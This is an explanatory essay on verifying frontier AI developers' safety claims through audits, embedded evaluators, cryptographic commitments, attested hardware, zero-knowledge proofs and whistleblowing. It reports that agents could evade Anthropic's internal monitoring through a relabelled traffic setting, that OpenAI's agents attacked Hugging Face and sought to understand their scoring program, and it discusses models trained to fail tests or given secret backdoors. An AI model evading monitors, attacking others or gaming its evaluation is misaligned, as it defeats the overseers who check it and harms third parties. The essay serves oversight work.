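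Level 1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But at level 2, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so even if the most advanced companies met this goal, an outsider who suspected their leaders of bad faith would have little more reason to trust them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that a very sceptical party would hesitate to rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high, and that in January 2026 level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

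Level 2 would be more useful against a dishonest employee whose superiors are honest. The auditors would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, so they might discover that a tester at Alder-3's company had allowed only one try per question. If the company had run 50 evaluations and the auditors repeated ten of them at random, they would have a 20% chance of picking the one the tester had softened. That chance would fall to zero if the tester could suggest which ten to repeat.

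If a company denies auditors access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse inference, much as financial auditors qualify or withhold their opinion when they can't get the evidence. Obstruction then counts against the company even if no one can prove its motive. This works only if the auditors know the evidence exists, so the proposal also calls for random samples of logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and rewards for employees who report omissions.

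Brundage and colleagues found that, in existing practice, outside assessors rarely if ever received training data or access to a model's internals. Assessments seldom lasted more than a few weeks, and some took only days. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of a test, or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the assessors' questions. All this could happen at an honest company that was short of time and computing power, but it would also benefit a dishonest one.

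Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out assessments helped write the proposal, and those organisations could benefit if audits became standard. The writers are also among the people who know most about how assessments go wrong, and much of what they report is unflattering to their own field.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most assessors have worked remotely, accessing the model over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues that companies should also host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's. The paper focuses on how companies use AI internally. It proposes that evaluators examine whether the company properly monitors its AI agents, whether the agents can escape the restrictions on them, and whether the models are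 developing harmful tendencies during training.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

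Some other industries already have on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank examiners keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But these inspectors work under public law, whereas an AI company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave unless a contract or a law prevents it.

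Charnock and colleagues' scheme should make some kinds of deception harder, although they do not grade it by how well it would resist deliberate deception, as Brundage and colleagues do with theirs. A company that sends documents to an outside assessor only has to make them consistent with one another. If an evaluator works on site, the documents also have to match what engineers say informally, what the monitoring system does when somebody tests it, and what people decide in meetings, so more employees would have to lie or at least keep quiet.

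However, the recommended security measures could help a dishonest executive. To protect trade secrets, the company might log evaluators' activity on company laptops, escort them to sensitive areas and screen whatever they take away. These precautions are reasonable, since an evaluator could also be careless or dishonest, but they would let the executive see which files the evaluators had opened and whom they had interviewed. According to the paper, too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. A company could reduce this danger by giving the activity logs to a board committee or another body outside management's control, and letting the security team see them only after an alarm.

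Employees may also say less when an evaluator is present, or move awkward conversations to private channels. They are likely to be especially careful if they fear being fired for speaking frankly. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 may have increased that fear.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who find something serious report it first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the response is inadequate, and in exceptional cases to the government. If the leaders are dishonest, the senior employee may be too, and a report to that employee would give the leaders time to prepare. The agreement could allow evaluators to skip a stage when they suspect the person who would receive the report.

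Permanent evaluators may also come to like the people they are checking, or hope to work for them. The paper suggests having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings, replacing evaluators from time to time, and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Certain senior American bank examiners have to wait a year.

### The first two engagements

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One was that the system monitored only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label, which let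 it avoid the monitoring altogether. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left the work of subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

The pilot is good evidence that an insider's access helps a competent evaluator find mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because Anthropic had invited METR to look for weaknesses and presumably wanted to know about them. The pilot also covered only some of the monitoring systems, and the two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR included findings from the visit in a wider report on four developers, which it could publish without the developers' approval. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR acknowledged in that report that it had omitted some supporting context without marking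 each omission for the public.

The other engagement followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate what the agents had done and why. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI let them return to clarify questions and deal with problems in their early drafts. They also asked for and discussed a fuller set of the agents' transcripts. One of their main conclusions was that the agents had wanted to understand how the program scoring them worked.

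The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The published report described these limits and explained how much the redactions mattered, so readers could allow for them. This disclosure would have been a weak safeguard if OpenAI had wanted to hide something important, although the extra visits suggest that the company was fairly cooperative.

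A dishonest company would want broad redaction rights to hide unfavourable findings, but an honest one might also want them because its lawyers don't yet know what an investigation will reveal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed narrower rules under which a developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, since almost any serious safety failure would interest competitors and customers. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle disputes about particular passages.

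In September Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. These promises go well beyond a three-week visit by one person. Their value will depend on details such as who chooses the evaluators and whether a company can end the arrangement after a bad report.

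Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication of the findings but still require disclosure that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade nervous companies to take part. It would let a dishonest company commission several assessments and publish only the most favorable, but outsiders could at least count the unpublished ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend against letting developers block findings.

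### Laws that call for audits

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. This makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But if "retain" means that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Illinois will have adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A compliance auditor may also have little to check if the framework promises very little. If Alder-3's maker had promised only to run "appropriate" tests, the auditor would have to decide whether one try per question was appropriate, because the framework would not specify a number.

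The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, this applies only if a company can find suitable ones, and companies could use the shortage of evaluators as an excuse not to use any. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

California's legislators have considered two other approaches, described here as they stood in 2025. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general would have to identify that certifier and withdraw its licence. AB 1405 would require AI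 auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. A public register makes auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't ensure that they are competent or independent.

The White House Accord leaves even more open.

### Who accredits the auditors, and who pays them

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't specify who may carry out its assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. For example, a company might hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree to a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation.

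Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring her business and exclude some of her competitors. She may still be right about the Accord, and the firm in her example, which checks its own designs, does have a conflict of interest. But her own financial interest is a reason to look closely at who would write the requirements. Rules modelled on financial and security audits might favour established assurance firms over small research groups like METR, where one employee found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Rules written by the research groups might give too little weight to experience in tracing a decision through a large company's records. Desai accepts that auditing needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

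Brundage and colleagues propose that the organisations evaluating AI set up an accreditation programme, with different certificates for different specialities. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the board the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Supervision is probably more important than the certificates. Gujarat's pollution auditors had degrees, certificates and a regulator that could disqualify them, but they still filed false reports until somebody began to repeat their measurements.

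The payment question is harder because there are so few developers. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. An AI auditor with six clients that pay equally would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI auditors might have to be higher, or that they could also take other work.

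They also list other possible funders: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or business customers who need to know whether a model is safe. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. But its interest probably stops at the most it could have to pay. If a policy covers $1 billion of damage, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

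An AI auditor paid from a common fund would still depend on developers for access to their models. A charity may pay METR's staff, for example, but it can't give them access to Anthropic's next model. Pooled payment would therefore do more to make auditors independent if a law or a binding contract also guaranteed future access to those who publish unfavorable findings.

### Does an audit only move the trust?

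Enron's investors relied on its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. A sceptic might say that with any audit, the public merely trusts one party it can't check instead of another.

An audit requires trust in the auditor, but that can be much easier to justify than trust in the developer. Alder-3's maker stands to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early launch. An auditor on a fixed fee earns nothing from it, unless the company has found a way to reward a favourable report. If the company and the auditor are each 10% likely to be dishonest, independently of each other, the chance that both are is 1%. Letting the company choose and pay the auditor creates a connection between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are dishonest rises to 5.5%, by the formula for two approvers. The remedies from Gujarat can be understood as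 ways to reduce that correlation.

Rotating auditors is the weakest of these measures. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, and the auditors still lied, because each new firm had the same reason to please the client. In AI, rotation might reduce the influence of friendships that form over months in the same office, but it would also lose expertise. Only someone who understood the infrastructure could see the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, and every new evaluator would have to learn that infrastructure from scratch.

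Random assignment is more promising because it stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Suppose there are five qualified auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of being willing to overlook a problem. A company that can tell which ones are lenient has a 67% chance of finding at least one, but a randomly drawn auditor has only a 20% chance of being lenient. The draw would have to account for expertise, since a specialist in deceptive models may know little about biology. The company might also demand a veto on security grounds. That is not unreasonable, as countries can refuse individual nuclear inspectors, but each refusal gives the company some influence over who audits it. One solution would be to vet the whole pool in advance and allow no objections afterwards.

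Paying auditors from a pooled fund stops developers from using fees to reward lenient audits, but the audits then depend on who runs the fund. If an industry body runs it, the largest developers may influence that body. If a government runs it and wants a dangerous model for itself, it could appoint lax auditors. Two funds under different control, each paying its own auditors, would make both kinds of interference harder.

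Rechecking comes closest to answering the sceptic, because it lets the public rely on an auditor without knowing whether the auditor is honest. In Gujarat, it also worked partly because auditors expected it. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system once they had seen a recheck there. But random rechecks deter best when auditors do many audits. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 89%. An AI auditor may write only two reports a year, which would reduce that chance to 36%. With so few audits, it would make sense to recheck part of every one.

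The rechecking team would need the auditors' records and, because developers often change their models, an exact copy of the model the auditors tested. It would also need its own source of evidence. Gujarat's engineers could put their own instruments into a chimney, but auditors of an AI company depend on it for the model, the logs and the training data. If Alder-3's maker had removed the incriminating files before the auditors arrived, the rechecking team would examine the same incomplete set and reach the same wrong answer, even if both teams were honest.

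## Which safety claims can be verified without trusting the developer?

The auditors depend on the company's own files. Programmers have had a similar problem for decades, because anyone who checks a program has to use other programs that somebody else wrote.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the computer runs. A compiler's developers normally use the existing version to compile the next one.

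Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a dishonest programmer could exploit this. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into every new version of itself. After compiling the altered source code once, he could delete both changes from it. The source code of the compiler and the login program then contained no trace of them, but every login program the compiler produced still accepted his password.

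Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had used the compiler as his example, but he thought the trick would work in any program that handles other programs. He expected it to be harder to find at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered with a test that uses a second compiler. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code. We compile that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source specifies, although its binary will differ from A's because B translates code differently. We then use this new compiler to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with, the final binary should match A's bit for bit, because both were compiled from A's source by a program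 that follows that source. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, because B never inserted it.

The test assumes that compiler B does not contain the same trick, though B can have other faults if they don't affect this job. We still have to trust B that far, but to defeat the test an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in matching ways, and we can choose B from many candidates. Compilation must also give the same output every time. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is any good.

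AI developers can't copy this method directly. Because of tiny variations in hardware, two runs of the same training procedure never produce exactly the same weights, so a rerun can't be matched bit for bit against the original. A model's training data is its nearest equivalent to source code, but the data can look harmless even when it isn't. Researchers have instead developed several partial substitutes, which differ greatly in cost.

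### Fixing the evidence in advance

The easiest substitute for trust is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a file without revealing it. The company runs its model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit changes the string unpredictably. With a standard 256-bit hash, a developer trying to find two models with the same string would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. If the makers of Alder-3, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, publish its hash on Monday, they can't pass off a different model as the same one on Friday. The calculation takes minutes on ordinary hardware.

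An outsider can commit to a test in the same way. If the test is short, someone could guess the questions and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the outsider adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number later with the questions.

If the company sees the questions before it commits to the model, it can train the model to fail them. The outsider can also steer the score if she can still change the test after seeing the answers. Having both sides commit first prevents this.

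Even with commitments, a company can test its model five times and mention only the lowest score. A public append-only log can help. Each new entry includes a hash of the entries before it, so altering or deleting an old result would change every later hash, and an observer who had saved a recent hash would notice. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

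A log is useful only if it records results automatically, because a company could otherwise leave out unwelcome ones. Its operator could also show regulators one history and the public another. Independent observers can detect this by comparing the latest hash each has received.

### A secret test in a sealed machine

Running a test in a trusted execution environment is one way to establish that it took place as described, which neither a commitment nor a log can do. This environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The computer's chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software ran, using a key that the chip's manufacturer controls.

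Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around such hardware for companies that won't hand over their weights and auditors who won't hand over their questions. For Alder-3 it could work like this:

1. The company publishes the hash of Alder-3's weights.
2. An outsider writes 100 questions on biological weapons, with instructions to allow ten tries at each, and publishes a hash of the whole test.
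3. A protected machine starts up with published software and attests to it. The company and the outsider each check the attestation, then send their files in encrypted form that only this machine can open.
4. The machine hashes both files, runs the test in a sealed compartment, and signs one statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. The statement goes into the public log.
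5. When a customer later uses Alder-3, the protected machine that serves it hashes the weights it has loaded and refuses to start if they differ from those in the log. The customer's software checks an attestation of this before sending anything.

The score is about 80%, well over the company's warning threshold of 50%. The outsider gets this result without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the company. The company can't report the 15% that a single try would have given instead, because the log records which model took which test and what it scored.

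Schnabl and colleagues built a working but slow prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro hardware. The protected machine produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an unprotected ordinary processor. If each answer in the Alder-3 test took 500 tokens, the test would cost about $29 at the prototype's price but take more than three days, even with a model far smaller than a frontier one.

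Most of this overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that have their own protection, but in 2025 that protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, and large models need several. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the protected machine. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A similar loss in a test of dangerous abilities could hide an ability the test was meant to detect.

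### What the company could still misstate

A dishonest company could let all five steps run correctly and still mislead people.

| Claim | How it could mislead although every hash matches |
|---|---|
| "An outsider tested our strongest model" | The company uses a stronger one internally and has never published its hash |
| "Customers get the model the outsider tested" | The weights match, but customers also get search tools, a different hidden prompt or more time for reasoning |
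| "Alder-3 lacks this ability" | The company trained it to fail questions of this kind |
| "The low score comes from an independent test" | The company persuaded the outsider to allow only one try |
| "Our service runs on attested hardware" | Some large customers use a separate service that doesn't |

The company can be made to commit to more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the numerical precision, the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget among the things customers currently can't verify. A commitment could cover all of these, along with the tools and safety filters. If xAI had published such a commitment for Grok, the unauthorised changes to its prompt would have produced a different hash.

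But honest companies change their prompts and filters constantly, and each change would also produce a new hash. Someone would have to decide which changes are too small to matter and which invalidate the test result. A dishonest company would want as many changes as possible to count as too small to matter.

The claim about which model customers receive is probably the easiest to verify. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by FAR.AI, describes proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would help developers detect an insider who tampered with the model in use, so even a company that wants only protection from its own engineers has a reason to build something outsiders could use to check the company.

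### Proofs about training data

A company that trained Alder-3 to fail biology questions would have left evidence in the training data. Outsiders who ask for that data need some assurance that it is what the company used.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a verifier a transcript of the training run, consisting of the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then looks for signs that the developer fabricated part of the transcript.

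The first safeguard is meant to prevent a company from inventing a false training history that fits the real model. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and the proposal requires the company to derive both from a hash of the entire dataset. If the company later claims a dataset that differs by even one character, the order will be completely different, and the checkpoints won't fit it.

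A second test uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*.

If the average loss on unseen documents is 3.2 and the loss on *d* is 3.0, then *M* is 0.2. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If the company claims to have used a batch of documents between two checkpoints and *M* doesn't jump for those documents, the company probably didn't use them.

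The third test is to repeat the training between two checkpoints and check whether the result is close enough to the company's. This takes a lot of computation, so the verifier does it only for suspicious or randomly chosen segments. The other tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training when the verifier sampled 1% of the data.

In experiments on models with up to 1 billion parameters, these methods caught every previously published way of forging such transcripts. They also caught some secret additions of training data. When the researchers added 5% extra data from a different source to one segment of training, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the discrepancy.

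However, a company can escape detection by adding only a little undisclosed data. Suppose a training run has 18 segments, as in the main experiment, and the verifier retrains three at random. If the company added undisclosed data to nine segments, the verifier has a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If it tampered with only one, the chance is 17%, and even then a small addition may not make that segment stand out. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect a backdoor inserted this way, or one made by a slight change to the weights. The method could catch a company that lied about a large part of its data, but probably not an engineer who added a few hundred examples to give the model a secret loyalty.

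The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the training data doesn't exist in advance. That is a serious gap now that developers rely heavily on it. The verifier also has to see the company's data, code and weights, so the company has to trust the verifier to keep them safe.

Proving that a company did not train on a given dataset is even harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to verify this as an open question. A company that claims to have removed all virology papers would have to account for everything else it trained on, including text that paraphrased those papers.

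### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs, which for an AI model would usually be the weights. Unlike attested hardware, the proof does not depend on a chip maker's honesty.

There are shortcuts for checking a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, we can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*. A wrong *C* will almost always fail, and for tables with 10,000 rows and columns the test takes thousands of times fewer steps than the full multiplication. Modern proof systems combine more elaborate shortcuts of this kind with commitments, so the checker never sees the tables. One common technique, the sumcheck protocol, reduces a claim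 about a sum of a million terms to 20 short rounds of random questions.

Checking a proof therefore takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to redo the calculation in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips are not built for, and account for every intermediate value. The paper also compiles the computing requirements that developers of different systems have reported. The table adds two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable.

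| System | What it proves | Largest model | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve | That a committed model produced a reply | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | 72–94 times ordinary GPU time |
| Sable | The same, including random choices and where the reply stops | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41–50 times the ordinary calculation |
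| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on an outsider's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |
| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes, or about 1,000 times the step itself |

Progress on proofs of inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, has been fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a 400-billion-parameter model, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The hardware and baselines differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

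*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that evaluators need this too, because they can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

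Outsiders could check whether a company is using the model it claims to use by picking one reply in 1,000 at random and demanding proof that the model produced it. The company would have to commit to each reply before learning which ones they had picked. Proving every reply would be unaffordable, at 72–94 times the usual cost, but proving this sample would add about 7–9%. If the company secretly substituted a weaker model for 3,000 replies, it would have a 95% chance of facing at least one demand it couldn't meet.

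The prototype isn't ready for this. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Ordinary services use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. The company would therefore have to serve the provable version or accept a looser match that makes cheating easier.

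Another weakness of FlashProve, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), is that it accepts a reply the company has cut short as a complete one. This could matter in a safety test, where the dangerous part of an answer may come at the end. Solberg's company built Sable, a competing system, though he also credits FlashProve with several advantages, including smaller proofs. Sable proves where a reply should stop, but it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. It also uses a whole-number version of the model that agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 86% of the time, so customers would get a noticeably different model.

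*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along a chosen path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the assurance is statistical because the checker sees only part of the calculation, and the revealed path includes some of the model's weights.

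Proofs of training are much further off. If VeriLoRA's factor of 1,000 applied to a full training run that cost $100 million, proving the run would cost about $100 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving only what the finished model can do. The company commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test, then proves the resulting score without revealing the model. The computation needed does not depend on how long training lasted. However, the proof gives no information about how the model was trained, and a model with a backdoor that the test didn't trigger would still get a valid certificate.

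### A correct calculation of the wrong thing

Suppose Alder-3's maker writes the biology test itself, allows one try per question, and runs it with every protection described so far. The machine is genuine, the log is complete, and a zero-knowledge proof covers each answer. Anyone can then verify that Alder-3 scored 15%. It would still be wrong to conclude from this score that Alder-3 is safe, because an attacker can keep trying after the first attempt fails.

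Cryptography can establish that somebody carried out a stated procedure, but not that the procedure was the right one. A proof compares what happened with an exact description of what should have happened. When the question is whether a test was run as stated, the test's own code is that description. To prove that the right test was chosen, the description would have to define "meaningful" help to a novice precisely enough for a computer to apply, and people would still have to judge whether the definition was a good one.

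Even FlashProve's mathematical claims can't be verified by machine alone. Its developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. According to Help Net Security, somebody still has to check by hand whether the Lean statements describe the same system as the paper and the running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they do.

Evaluating a safety test requires at least two judgements, one about whether its laboratory questions predict what a novice could really do and one about how much risk to accept. The first is for biologists, people who have studied past weapons programmes, and testers who are good at drawing out a model's abilities. They could compare test scores with the results of supervised trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help. The second is not a technical judgement, and the people who would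 bear the risk have a better claim to make it than the company does. In practice, it would fall to legislators and regulators, imperfect as they are.

A company's own staff often understand its model best, and companies will raise this as an objection. But staff can contribute that knowledge without having the final word, for example by proposing questions or explaining why a test is unfair. The objection is also weaker when several outside teams write tests independently. If three teams each commit to a secret test and two find the model dangerous, the company can't easily blame one eccentric examiner, and the disagreement between the teams would show where the science is uncertain.

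Cryptography can make such judgements easier to criticise afterwards. Once a test has served its purpose, its writers can publish it, and the old hash will show that these were the questions they used. Other experts could then see that the test allowed only one try. But nobody can reuse published questions, because developers could train on them. Questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish at all, so a small group with security clearance would have to review those.

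### Whom the checks still require us to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware's manufacturer. Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and is also a major investor in Anthropic, so an evaluation of Claude on that hardware would depend on a company with money at stake in the result. Google has a similar conflict of interest because it makes both AI chips and AI models. There is no evidence that either company has forged an attestation, but a scheme meant to work without good faith should not depend on their honesty.

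An honest manufacturer can also make a faulty chip. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on protected hardware, and a developer that runs its own data centre is well placed to try them because it has physical access to the machine and as much time as it likes. Thompson's warning about tricks hidden in a processor also applies.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This is close to Wheeler's idea of using a second compiler. Using several systems makes forgery harder but leaks easier, because the weights and the secret questions are in more places. If each of three systems had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%.

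Whoever holds the signing keys must also be trustworthy. A thief with a chip maker's key could sign results for tests that never happened. Some proof systems have a similar weakness. Their setup uses a secret number that its creators are supposed to destroy, and anyone who kept it could produce false proofs. Organisations reduce this risk by having many people each contribute part of the number, so a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

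Most customers will never check a proof themselves. An app will do it for them and display a tick. If Alder-3's maker wrote the app, the customer is trusting the company again, but an independent programmer could expose a false tick by checking the same proofs with other software. A few such programmers can protect everyone else, as long as the company can't identify them and treat them differently.

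The test writer may be the hardest person to avoid trusting. If she gives the company the questions in advance, it can train Alder-3 to fail them before committing to the weights, and every later step will still be valid. Drawing the test at random from a pool with many contributors would limit how much any one contributor could leak.

None of these methods can reveal a model that the company keeps for its own use and never declares. An outsider who can see the company's records of computing power might find a discrepancy. Otherwise, only the people who work with the model would know that it exists.

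## Can employees expose bad faith from inside?

People who work with an undeclared model may also know why the company never declared it. An employee may have heard a manager ask for one try per question instead of ten, watched a colleague discard four unwelcome results, or sent a warning that nobody acted on. None of this would show up in a model's weights or a published score.

Investigators can sometimes get the same evidence by demanding documents, as they did at Volkswagen and Boeing, but they need to know what to ask for. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint from members of Congress that OpenAI's reply to their earlier letter left out two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. OpenAI may not have thought the letter called for them. The public learned of the warnings only because employees talked to reporters.

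Employees can also be wrong. They may see only part of a project, misread a manager's reasons, or resent the person they accuse.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Journalists and industry regulators accounted for about 13% each.

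In nearly every case, some employees must have known about the fraud, so the 17% figure also suggests that most of them kept quiet. They had good reason to, since 82% of the employees the study could name said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Much health care fraud is against the government, and American law gives people who expose such fraud a share of what the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study includes only frauds that came to light, mostly financial misconduct, which is easier to recognise than a biology test that somebody has made too easy.

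Exposure is also more likely when more people know. Suppose 20 people at the company that makes Alder-3, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, know that its team softened the biology test, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a colleague's dismissal frightens them and halves each person's chance, the overall chance falls to about 40%. If the company lets only three people know, the overall chance is about 14%, even without intimidation. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. But a leader can reduce the number of potential witnesses by compartmentalising the work or giving it to AI systems.

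### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount he risked at nearly $2 million, and the essay *OpenAI exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth.

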